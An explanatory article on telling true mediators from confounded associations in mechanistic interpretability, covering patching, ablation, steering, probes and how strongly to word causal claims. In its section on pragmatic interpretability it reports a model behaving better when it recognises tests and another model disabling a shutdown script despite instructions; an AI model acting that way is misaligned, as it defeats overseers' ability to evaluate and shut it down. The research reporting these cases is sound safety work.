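# Telling mediators from confounded associations in mechanistic interpretability

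## What a mediator is, and what can be mistaken for one

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. Most of it concerns large language models, which take in text and assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. A typical finding links an internal variable to a behaviour. For example, a variable might be high when a user asks for help with a crime, and the model refuses those same requests. Researchers often go further and write that the variable *mediates* the refusal. This is a causal claim that the input changes the variable and that this change alters the output, so at least part of the input's effect on the behaviour passes through the variable.

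The term "mediator" comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods from epidemiology and computer science for finding the route by which a treatment has its effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, preprint) defines mediators as the nodes between an input cause and an output effect in a causal graph, and a mechanism as a causal chain from that cause to that effect. It adds that every component of a neural network can count as a mediator. Calling a component a mediator therefore tells us little until researchers specify which input's effect on which behaviour it carries. Much of the evidence researchers offer for such claims would look exactly the same if the component carried none of that effect.

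### The tools

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes are its *activations*, and a single entry in an activation vector is a neuron. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector at each position. This running sum is the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input.

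An internal variable can be as small as one neuron or as large as the whole output of a layer. It can also be a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons. Directions matter because, as Mueller and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept that a human would recognise may be spread across many neurons.

Researchers use four basic tools on these variables:

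- A *probe* is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the property is *decodable* from them.
- *Patching* replaces an activation in one run of the model with the value that the same activation took in a run on another input.
- *Ablation* removes what a component or direction contributes, usually by writing in zero or the component's average over many inputs.
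- *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations in order to push the behaviour one way.

Unlike a probe, which only observes the computation, the other three tools change it. They differ mainly in the value they write into it: a value from another input, an uninformative value, or a value the researcher chooses, which may never occur on ordinary text.

The field uses the word "decoding" for three different things. A probe decodes a property from a model's activations. A model decodes its input when it recovers the content of, for example, a message in an unusual encoding. A model also decodes when it generates text token by token (in "greedy decoding" it takes the most probable token each time). Any of the three can succeed while another fails. A probe might detect from the activations that a message is in code even though the model cannot recover what the message says, and a model that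 does recover it might still produce an answer that the scoring program cannot parse. From here on, "decodable" refers only to probes. An *input decoding failure* occurs when the model cannot recover the content of its input. An *output failure* occurs when the text it generates is garbled, cut off or unreadable to the scorer.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation can be defined using a graph with three nodes. X is the input, or some feature of it that the experimenter varies. M is an internal variable, and Y is a measure of the behaviour. Arrows run from X to M and from M to Y. A third arrow runs directly from X to Y and represents every route through the network that avoids M.

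Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, give an example involving gender bias. The prompt is "The nurse said that", and Y is the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". The model assigns 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they change "nurse" to "man", the probabilities become 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", and the ratio rises to about 13.1.

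The *total effect* is the full change in Y when X changes and everything downstream is free to respond. Vig and colleagues express it as a proportion of the starting ratio, which gives about 92.6. To measure the *direct effect* of X relative to a neuron M, the experimenter feeds in "man" but holds M at the value it had for "nurse". Any remaining change in Y must have bypassed M. To measure the *indirect effect*, the experimenter keeps the prompt as "nurse" and sets only M to the value it would have had for "man". Any resulting change in Y came through M.

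Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they need not in a nonlinear one. In an example from Pearl (2001), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a patient takes aspirin if and only if she receives a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Giving her the drug while holding her aspirin at zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, giving her aspirin without the drug also does nothing, so the indirect effect is zero too. Yet the total effect is not zero, because a patient who receives the drug also takes aspirin and recovers. Neural networks are nonlinear and can contain interactions of this kind, so different formulas for the indirect effect can give different answers.

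Mediation can also be trivial. If a researcher copies the entire residual stream, at every token position, from the "man" run into the "nurse" run, the later layers receive no other input, so the output becomes that of the "man" run. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, but the researcher has learned almost nothing. A mediation claim becomes more informative, and easier to get wrong, as M gets smaller and its description more specific.

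### What else makes M and Y go together

Suppose that M predicts Y very well across many prompts. The causal graph in which M mediates X's effect on Y would explain this, but so would at least three other graphs.

The first thing that can be mistaken for a mediator is a *by-product*, a variable that has the same causes as the behaviour but no influence on it. The smallest example has four variables. X is 0 or 1, and the network copies it into two places, so M1 = X and M2 = X. The output depends only on the first copy, so Y = M1. The table shows the two ordinary runs, followed by the four in which an experimenter overwrites one of the copies.

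| Run | X | M1 | M2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write 1 into M1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Write 1 into M2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Write 0 into M1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Write 0 into M2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In ordinary runs, probes on M1 and M2 both predict Y perfectly, and more such runs would not distinguish the two. Interventions distinguish them, because overwriting M1 always flips Y and overwriting M2 never does. The total effect of X on Y is 1, and the indirect effect is 1 through M1 and 0 through M2. M2 predicts Y only because X causes both.

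The residual stream carries information forward whether or not a later layer uses it, so we should expect a trained model to contain many variables like M2. This is the standing objection to treating probes as evidence of mechanism. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the 2020 conference version of the study above by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, states in its abstract that such methods measure "whether the information exists, not whether it is actually used by the model". Mueller and colleagues likewise warn that probing returns many false positives. Another difficulty, which the toy example hides, is that a powerful probe can learn the property from its own training data, so its success partly reflects the probe and not the model.

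In the second rival explanation, M and Y share a cause W other than X, such as the prompt's length or topic. W influences M and also influences Y by a route that doesn't pass through M, so M and Y are correlated although neither affects the other. W is then a *confounder*. For example, if the harmful prompts in a study of refusal happen to be short, a variable that tracks prompt length will predict refusal even if harmfulness has no influence on that variable.

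The third rival is harder to detect because in this case M really does affect Y. Let M3 = W, where W is again 0 or 1 and is some feature of the prompt other than X, and let Y = M1 + M3. If X and W vary independently across the prompts, M3 correlates with Y at about 0.71, and overwriting M3 changes Y every time. M3 is not a mediator, because X does not set it and so none of X's effect can pass through it, but an experimenter who had only these two results might call it one. M3 is a *contributory association*. The term also covers any variable that goes with the behaviour, and perhaps adds to it, but has not yet been shown to carry the input's effect.

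If the prompts are badly matched, so that W is 1 whenever X is 1, the ordinary runs give Y = 0 when X = 0 and Y = 2 when X = 1. Patching M3 from an X = 1 run into an X = 0 run raises Y from 0 to 1, half of the natural difference. This increase is an effect of W, though it can be mistaken for an indirect effect of X through M3. It disappears if the experimenter changes X while keeping W fixed, because M3 then has the same value in both runs and patching it changes nothing.

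| Structure | Arrows | Does M predict Y? | Does X change M? | Does changing M alone change Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | X → M → Y | yes | yes | yes |
| By-product of X | M ← X → Y | yes | yes | no |
| Confounder W | M ← W → Y | yes | no, though X may go along with W | no |
| Contributor outside X's route | W → M → Y, X → Y | yes | no, though X may go along with W | yes |

The last two columns must both hold for changes of the same size. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, give a case where they seem not to. They re-examined a published variable in Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small Google model, that is active when a question concerns a person or film the model doesn't know. The variable is a latent of a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. It tracks unfamiliarity,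 and steering with it strongly raises the rate at which the model declines to answer. But this steering adds a vector roughly twice as long as the residual stream itself. When Che and Li set the latent to values it takes on natural inputs, abstention barely changed. Copying its value from an unfamiliar-entity prompt into a matched familiar one transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference.

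Che and Li ran the same kind of test on a direction for refusing instructions and detected an effect at natural values, so it is less likely that the gentler test is too weak to find anything. X changes this latent, and a large enough change in the latent alters Y, but the change that X ordinarily produces accounts for little of the behaviour. The result concerns one latent in one model, and Che and Li note that a weak score limits the evidence for a claim without excluding other causal roles. It still shows that tracking and steering, even together, are not sufficient for mediation.

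### From drug trials to language models

Epidemiologists met these problems first. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland formalised the question of how much of a treatment's effect does not pass through a given intermediate variable. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not pass through high blood pressure. Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" as the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had without treatment. Pearl adopted this definition in 2001 and renamed the effect the "natural direct effect".

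Pearl also wanted a general account of indirect effects. Holding M fixed isolates the direct effect of X on Y, but isolating the indirect effect would require removing the arrow from X to Y, and holding a variable fixed can't do that. His solution was to consider what would happen if the treatment were withheld but each patient were given as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. He extended the idea to effects along any chosen set of paths in a causal graph, without assuming that the system is linear.

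Nobody can carry out this definition in a human study. Suppose a trial assigns a drug at random, but patients also take aspirin, which is not randomized. The difference in recovery between the treated and untreated groups is due to the drug. But sicker patients may take more aspirin and also recover less often, so comparing patients who took aspirin with those who did not could make the effect of severity look like an effect of aspirin. Randomizing aspirin as well would solve that problem, but it would measure the drug's effect when everyone takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural effect depends instead on how much aspirin each patient would take under a given treatment. As Pearl reports from Robins and Greenland, measuring it would require testing the same patients both with and without the treatment, which is impossible because patients who have been treated can no longer be tested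 as untreated.

Analysts of human data therefore have to make an assumption, usually that no unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) sets out the stricter form that natural effects require, which also rules out any confounder of mediator and outcome that the treatment causes. The trial's own data cannot establish that these conditions hold.

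The obstacle doesn't arise in a neural network. Vig and colleagues point out that the same "patient", a sentence, can receive both treatments, because running the model on "The nurse said that" doesn't change the model for a run on "The man said that". An experimenter can record a neuron's value in the second run, then repeat the first run with that value written in. This third run computes the nested hypothetical in Pearl's definition. Writing a value into M also cuts every arrow into M for that run, including arrows from confounders nobody has thought of. For the narrow question of what Y does when M takes this value on this prompt, an experiment therefore replaces the assumption.

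Correlation alone is poor evidence of mediation inside a network. Vig and colleagues describe the network as a causal graph in which the input is a common ancestor of every other node. Any activation and any output therefore share a cause, so we should expect some correlation between them even if the activation has no effect on the output.

Mueller and colleagues trace the first signs of intervention on networks to 2017 and 2018, when some researchers used a probe's gradients to alter a language model's activations and others forced individual neurons on or off, in image generators among other networks. In 2020, Vig and colleagues added a way to score each neuron and attention head by its indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, they found that intervening on 10 of the heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them on one set of prompts about pronouns.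 Results like this encouraged many attempts to localise behaviours in particular components.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in *Computational Linguistics*, classifies interpretability research by the type of mediator it studies and the method it uses to search for one. It calls for standardised evaluations, because most studies still use their own. The preprint also points out that sparse autoencoders, like probes, find features by correlation, so these features are candidates that still need a causal test.

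### Where confounding still enters

An intervention on M shows what happened to Y in that run. Researchers usually also want to claim that M represents a certain concept and that the model relies on it in ordinary operation. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers should state the conditions under which this larger claim follows, which they call its identification assumptions. For patching, they list three: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten well-known papers they read had a section on such assumptions, although six partly discussed some of them. That sample was small and hand-picked, and it had a single coder. A second audit used two coders and covered thirty papers, but worked from titles and abstracts.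 Neither audit measures how common the omission is across the field, and Lin and Liu do not claim that either does. The assumptions fail in four main places.

*The choice of prompts.* Experimenters vary X by editing text, and an edit usually changes more than one thing. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender that the sentence suggests and also removes an occupation. A neuron that responds to occupations will differ between the two runs, and patching it may well shift the balance of "he" and "she". As with the badly matched prompts above, the indirect effect is real, but it comes from the change in occupation rather than the change in gender.

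Patching shows that a vector matters, but the researcher chooses how to label it. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a refusal that seems to depend on a concept of toxicity might instead depend on a superficial correlate, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. If the toxic requests in a data set mention such groups and the harmless ones do not, both labels fit the vector equally well, and repeating the intervention on the same data won't show which label is correct. This matters in practice because a model that refuses because of the correlate will refuse harmless questions about those groups and may comply with toxic requests that don't mention them.

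*Side effects of the intervention.* An experimenter who means to change only M may change other variables too, because a vector in the residual stream rarely contains just one. Overwriting a whole layer disturbs all the features it carries. Mueller and colleagues cite findings that when a researcher ablates one attention head, other heads can compensate, so that a component the model normally uses appears dispensable. An intervention can also make a component appear to matter when the model doesn't normally use it. In 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues, which Lin and Liu treat as their clearest case, patching what looked like the right direction produced the expected change in behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it within the same subspace. The effect therefore did not prove that the model normally depends on the first direction.

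Y is a number that a scoring procedure assigns to the output, and it can depend on things other than the behaviour being studied. Vig and colleagues measured bias against the singular "they" using the model's probability for "they", which also includes the plural pronoun, and they had no way to separate the two. Che and Li used a language model to sort free-text answers into abstentions and other responses. Checked against two human annotators on 574 answers, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 (the average of its accuracy on abstentions and on other responses). That is good agreement, and random errors at this rate would only make a result less clear. Errors that correlate with the intervention are more dangerous. If steering makes answers short and confused, and the scorer counts such answers as refusals, M will appear to control refusal when it only controls whether the model can still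 write a sentence.

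## Deciding what to claim before running the experiment

Saying that a variable M "mediates" a behaviour Y can mean several things, and each calls for a different experiment. A team should therefore word its claim before choosing which experiments to run. If it intervenes first and words the claim later, several claims will often seem to fit the result, and the team may be tempted to choose the strongest because it makes the best abstract.

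The table lists five claims in rising order of strength. X is again the feature of the input that the experimenter varies.

| Claim | Evidence that licenses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Decodability*: a probe can read X from M | The probe predicts X on new prompts, and does much better than the same probe trained on random labels | Whether the model uses this information |
| *Association*: M goes with Y | M and Y vary together over ordinary runs | Whether M affects Y or both have a common cause |
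| *Effect*: changing M changes Y | An intervention on M shifts Y away from its value in the unmodified run | Whether X ever changes M in this way |
| *Mediation*: X's effect on Y passes through M | M takes the value that X would give it while the input stays as it was, and Y changes | What M computes, and what carries the rest of the effect |
| *Mechanism*: M is how the model produces Y | A tested account of what each component does and how the components depend on one another, with rival accounts excluded | Whether the account holds for other prompts and models |

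Decodability concerns only M and the input, not the behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. The comparison with random labels shows how much of the probe's success comes from the probe itself.

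Evidence for a stronger-sounding claim does not necessarily support the weaker ones. For example, a large steering vector may change Y even though M hardly varies on ordinary prompts, so an effect can exist without an association.

### From contributory association to mediator

A contributory association belongs in the rows for association and effect, one step short of mediation.

To go further and claim that M is a mediator, the experimenter needs a pair of prompts, x and x′, that differ in X and in nothing else that affects M or Y. Write M(x′) for the value of M on x′, and Y(x, m) for the behaviour when the prompt is x and M is set to m. A difference between Y(x, M(x′)) and Y(x, M(x)) is then evidence of mediation. This comparison tests the links from X to M and from M to Y together, since the difference is zero whenever X leaves M unchanged. A difference in the opposite direction to the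 total effect also counts as mediation, because the part of the effect that passes through M can oppose the rest. The experimenter still needs controls to show that the intervention changed M and little else.

Steering results often fall short here because steering changes M far more than X ever does, as in the case that Che and Li re-examined. Suppose that a harmful request raises M from 1 to 3, and that a researcher who adds 40 to M sees refusals of harmless requests rise from 5% to 90%. If refusals rose in proportion to M, the natural increase of 2 would account for about 4 percentage points. If the model refuses only once M passes 20, that increase would account for none. The steering experiment can't distinguish these cases without a run in which M is set to 3.

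### Stating the quantity

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to name their *estimand*, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. For a probe, the estimand is how well a classifier can predict X from M. For mediation, it is the indirect effect, the average of Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)) over many prompt pairs. Because these quantities differ, even a very precise estimate of the probe's accuracy does not estimate the indirect effect.

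To write out the estimand, researchers must specify choices that the word "mediates" leaves unstated. One is which interventions to average over. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a population of interventions, defined partly by the rule for choosing which components to patch. This rule is trivial if the component is fixed in advance, but researchers who sample from many candidates need to report how they did it. Another choice is the value to write into M. Mueller and colleagues warn that using a value from another prompt, setting M to a constant such as zero, and adding noise are different operations that will identify different components as influential.

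An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. In the earlier toy network, M1 and M2 both copy X, so ordinary runs cannot distinguish the hypothesis that the output depends on M1 from the hypothesis that it depends on M2. The indirect effect through M1 is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. An estimand is *identifiable* when every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value, so ordinary runs do not identify this effect.

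Writing 1 into M1 when X is 0 rules out the hypothesis that only M2 matters, because the output becomes 1. But the output might be 1 whenever *either* copy is 1. To rule that out, the experimenter must also write 0 into M1 when X is 1 and see whether the output becomes 0. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about real models, where a successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour depends on it or whether another component could do the same.

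### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl's ladder of causal questions has three rungs, from lowest to highest: whether A goes with B (*association*), whether changing A changes B (*intervention*), and whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been (*counterfactual*). Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with refusal. An associational study tests whether activations in some layer predict whether the model refuses. If they do, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An interventional study overwrites those activations and compares the rates of refusal. If the rates differ, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism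 or that the result will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). A counterfactual study examines one prompt that jailbroke the model to find which change in the model's activations would have produced a refusal, and its result applies only to that run.

They also compare the conclusions researchers hope to draw from common methods with the conclusions the evidence supports. In the table, a *circuit* is a set of connected components that together perform a task.

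| Method | Frequent conclusion | What the evidence supports | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents the concept and computes with it | The concept is decodable | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | The learned features are a unique set of concepts | A sparse set of features reconstructs the activations on the training data | Association |
| Automated description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text | Association |
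| Circuit discovery by ablation | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |
| Steering | The model represents the concept with this vector | The vector gives control over the behaviour | Intervention |

Joshi and colleagues put the "key mediator" conclusion on the counterfactual rung, but the codebook of their own pilot study puts the verb "mediates" on the interventional rung. This looks like a slip, though the word can be read in two ways. In the stronger sense, calling a component "a key mediator" suggests that other components could not have done the same job, which patching alone does not establish. In the weaker sense, the word refers only to an average indirect effect over a stated set of prompts.

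Even the modest quantity is counterfactual by Pearl's definition, but we can still obtain it by rerunning the network, because the prompt and the weights determine the next-token probabilities. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that a counterfactual requires an explicit model of what stays fixed, which patching lacks, and they say it is an open question when patching and counterfactuals coincide.

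Their caution applies more strongly when the model samples a whole answer at random. If a jailbroken run gave a harmful answer and a patched run gives a refusal, the difference may come from the patch or from luck in the sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to separate the two. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and taking the token with the highest total. The method infers random numbers that could have produced the observed text and reuses them in the patched run. A team needs a method like this to make a claim about one specific answer, but not to make a claim about average refusal rates, provided that it samples enough answers under both conditions.

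### How papers word their claims

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues estimated how often claims are worded more strongly than their evidence supports. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers under human oversight and assigned one rung to each claim's method and another to its wording. In the codebook, "correlates with" counted as association, "causally affects" and "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

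Of the 185 claims that received a valid score, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung in 76 of them, typically because a paper reported a patching result as "the circuit". It was two rungs in the other 23, as when a paper uses a probe result to claim that a model "encodes" something. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the pattern.

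The percentage depends heavily on which model classifies the claims. When seven language models reclassified the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in only 42% this time. Agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The codebook also made no allowance for hedges such as "may encode", and it counted "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even where it could simply be a name. Dropping the gaps that rest only on such conventions lowers the rate to 47.0%.

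In their checklist for authors, Joshi and colleagues classify "X encodes Y" as an association claim, but in their codebook they classify "encodes" as counterfactual. A probing paper that uses the word therefore has no gap by the checklist and a gap of two rungs by the codebook. They say the rate they report is not evidence against these papers' findings, which seems right. But since they classify "encodes" inconsistently themselves, authors should avoid the verb or follow it immediately with the experiment it summarises. Lin and Liu likewise propose a disclosure norm under which authors first state whether their claim is causal.

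### Causal relevance and causal role

A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often show that a component is relevant and then write as if they had shown its role.

Hu and colleagues' main example is birdsong. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain makes the song break down immediately, but destroying the region impairs the song only temporarily. If singing required an operation that only this region could perform, permanent loss should be at least as damaging as temporary loss. They argue that sudden silencing disrupts the circuits downstream, so the silencing experiment does not isolate what the region itself does.

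One region with this pattern is the nucleus NIf. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* notes that in adult birds the disruption lasts hours to days, but that inactivating NIf in juveniles returns their developing song to its earliest stage. A role inferred from adults may therefore be wrong for young birds, just as a role inferred from a single version of a model may be wrong for other versions.

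Networks recover in a similar way, but a network compensates for an ablated attention head within a single run, while a bird takes days. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of compensation varies from input to input, so the measured drop in performance mixes the head's own contribution with the response of the rest of the network.

To find a mediator's role, a researcher has to name the operation it performs and work out what else should follow from that operation. Suppose M mediates the effect of harmful requests on refusal. M might carry the judgement that the request is harmful, or it might only trigger the wording of a refusal. If it carries the judgement, raising M on a harmless request should also make the model say, when asked, that the request is harmful. If it only triggers the wording, the model should refuse but still call the request harmless. Both accounts predict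 the same indirect effect on refusal, so claiming that M is a mediator doesn't distinguish between them.

To claim a mechanism, a researcher must also explain how the roles fit together. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When experimenters silenced the region in one hemisphere, the preparatory activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before it was time to move. Apparently, either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, reports a similar case in the control of eye movements, where permanently removing either of two brain structures causes only a temporary deficit, but removing both causes a lasting one. These brains resemble the toy network whose output is 1 if either copy is 1. An experimenter who removed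 only one structure at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

This is why "M is the mechanism" is a much stronger claim than "M is a mediator". Mueller and colleagues say that finding influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding. They also want an explanation to use few components, cover a wide range of data, account for the behaviour in question and little else, and stay faithful to the original model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that the explanation must be falsifiable.

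### Who chooses the variables

Everything so far assumes that X, M and Y are already well defined. One objection is that defining them is most of the task, because causal inference starts from a list of variables and includes no procedure for choosing them. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point about his own field in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). The question of whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, since diet, surgery and illness may have different effects. "Harmfulness" and "truthfulness" are at least as vague. An analyst who splits harmfulness into illegality and cruelty will draw a different graph and may find a different mediator.

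Methods that learn their variables from data still depend on human choices, since researchers choose a sparse autoencoder's objective and the text it learns from. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in that text, no method can recover them separately from it. The choice of how to map variables to activations matters too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow arbitrarily complex maps between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, so such a match gives no information about the network.

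The objection can be partly answered. Writing a certain vector into a certain layer is an exact operation, and its effect on the output is a fact about the model whatever anyone calls the vector. The doubt is about the label, as it was with toxicity and its correlates, and labels have testable consequences. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a data set whose honest texts are also formal. Testing a feature on blunt honest texts and polite lies would show which of the two it tracks. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of variable as a hypothesis too, and checking whether a finding about single neurons holds for whole populations. They cite work in which the individual features of separately trained sparse autoencoders varied while the subspaces they occupied stayed the same. In such a case, a claim about the subspace is safer than one about any single feature.

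A team can also let other people check its definitions of X and Y, for example by publishing its definition of a harmful request with a sample of labelled prompts, so that others can see whether they would have labelled them the same way. These checks cannot test hypotheses that nobody thought to define. An analyst who never considers cruelty as a separate variable will not discover that it was the mediator, however good the statistics are. It is therefore sensible to claim only that M mediates the effect of harmfulness *as these prompts define it*.

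### When a handle on behaviour is enough

Some researchers doubt that this work is worthwhile. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why the authors' team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. It recommends picking a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, then using the simplest method that works.

Their opening example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising a test. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The researchers learned something important about the model without first proving that the vector mediates its recognition of tests.

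Seeing misbehaviour that the tests had missed is useful whatever the vector represents. But it is a causal claim to say that the model would misbehave 8% of the time if it did not suspect a test. That claim requires that the vector suppresses the suspicion without making the model behave worse in some other way. Nanda and colleagues say that the steering only partly solved the problem.

Sometimes the simplest method is to change the input without examining the model's internals. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish its mathematics problems and comply. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown takes absolute precedence, the model always complied. That experiment answered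 the question, and a claim about an internal mediator would have added little.

A handle is enough when the behaviour itself is the goal and the team can measure it under the conditions in which it will use the handle. Mueller and colleagues likewise place less weight on human understanding when the aim is to edit a model, although they still want evidence that the edit generalises and has few side effects. The team needs more than a handle when its conclusion goes beyond the tested conditions or is about *why* the model behaves as it does. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the question. They argue that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal.

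The two camps are closer than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn that a team can over-optimise a stand-in task, and give the hypothetical example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic reply, regards this as the main risk of their approach. Nanda and colleagues also accept tasks that test understanding directly, such as uncovering a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. A mediation claim meets both the pragmatic and the causal standard if it leads to a risky prediction about new prompts and that prediction proves correct.

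### One finding at five strengths

Suppose a team studies one direction in a chat model's layer 15, using 200 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic, length and phrasing, but only one asks for harmful help. The model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, a total effect of 85 percentage points. The table gives a sentence the team could write for each strength of claim, with invented results. The sentences for association and effect together describe a contributory association. Only the sentence for a mechanism needs experiments on other components.

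| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decodability | "From this direction, a linear probe tells harmful from harmless requests with 96% accuracy on new pairs, against 51% when we shuffle the training labels." |
| Association | "The model's activation along this direction is higher on requests that it refuses than on requests that it answers." |
| Effect | "Adding a vector along this direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 80%." |
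| Mediation | "When we give each harmless request the value that this direction has on its harmful twin, refusals rise from 5% to 39%. On these pairs, 34 of the 85 points of harmfulness's effect on refusal pass through the direction." |
| Mechanism | "Heads in layers 9 to 14 write a judgement of harmfulness onto this direction, and later layers read it there and begin a refusal. Cutting either link removes the effect, and no other component that we tested can replace it." |

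## Finding confounders in the prompts and labels

The team in the last example had 200 pairs of requests matched in topic, length and phrasing. Few teams start with such data. Harmful prompts usually come from one source and harmless prompts from another, and the sources differ in other ways too, any of which could be a confounder. The table lists five common candidates, with invented examples of how each could affect both the internal variable M and the behaviour Y.

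| Feature | How it could change M | How it could change Y by another route |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | M responds to political vocabulary | Political prompts draw more hostile text |
| Format | M responds to lettered answer options | The model replies with a single letter, which leaves no room for a refusal |
| Length | M drifts as the prompt gets longer | Long prompts lead to long answers, which hit the length limit |
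| Position | The researcher reads M at the last token, which is next to the key word in some prompts and far from it in others | The model gives more weight to instructions near the end |
| Wording | M responds to the word "kill", even in a question about computer processes | The same word makes the model refuse |

An encoding that the model cannot read belongs on this list too, since it can change both the activations and the answer.

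Labels can also introduce confounders. A prompt's label is often just the name of its source, so prompts with different labels also differ in whatever other ways their sources differ. An output's label comes from a scorer, and the score may depend on the topic. If a classifier tends to label political text toxic regardless of its tone, topic affects Y through the classifier even when the model's behaviour is the same.

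The choice of scorer can change a result considerably. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 35 models complied with harmful requests that were framed in different ways. A keyword rule detected 1 significant effect in 140 comparisons, while a language model judge detected 21. When the prompt presented the situation as real, average compliance fell by 5.8 percentage points according to the judge and by 0.6 according to the keyword rule. To check whether a scorer is biased by topic, a team can have people label a sample from each topic and compare the scorer's error rates across topics.

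### Matched pairs

The most direct remedy is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in X. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 such pairs to build a direction for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one reads like a user asking for help and the other explicitly mentions a benchmark or test. The two prompts also match in style, length and topic, so none of these can explain a difference in their activations.

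Matching does not show which part of the remaining difference matters. A direction that responds only to words such as "benchmark" would separate these pairs just as well as one that tracks whether the model is being tested. Writing some pairs with indirect cues would help distinguish the two. Careful pairs also take time to write, so data sets tend to be small, and the results apply only to prompts that have a natural counterpart.

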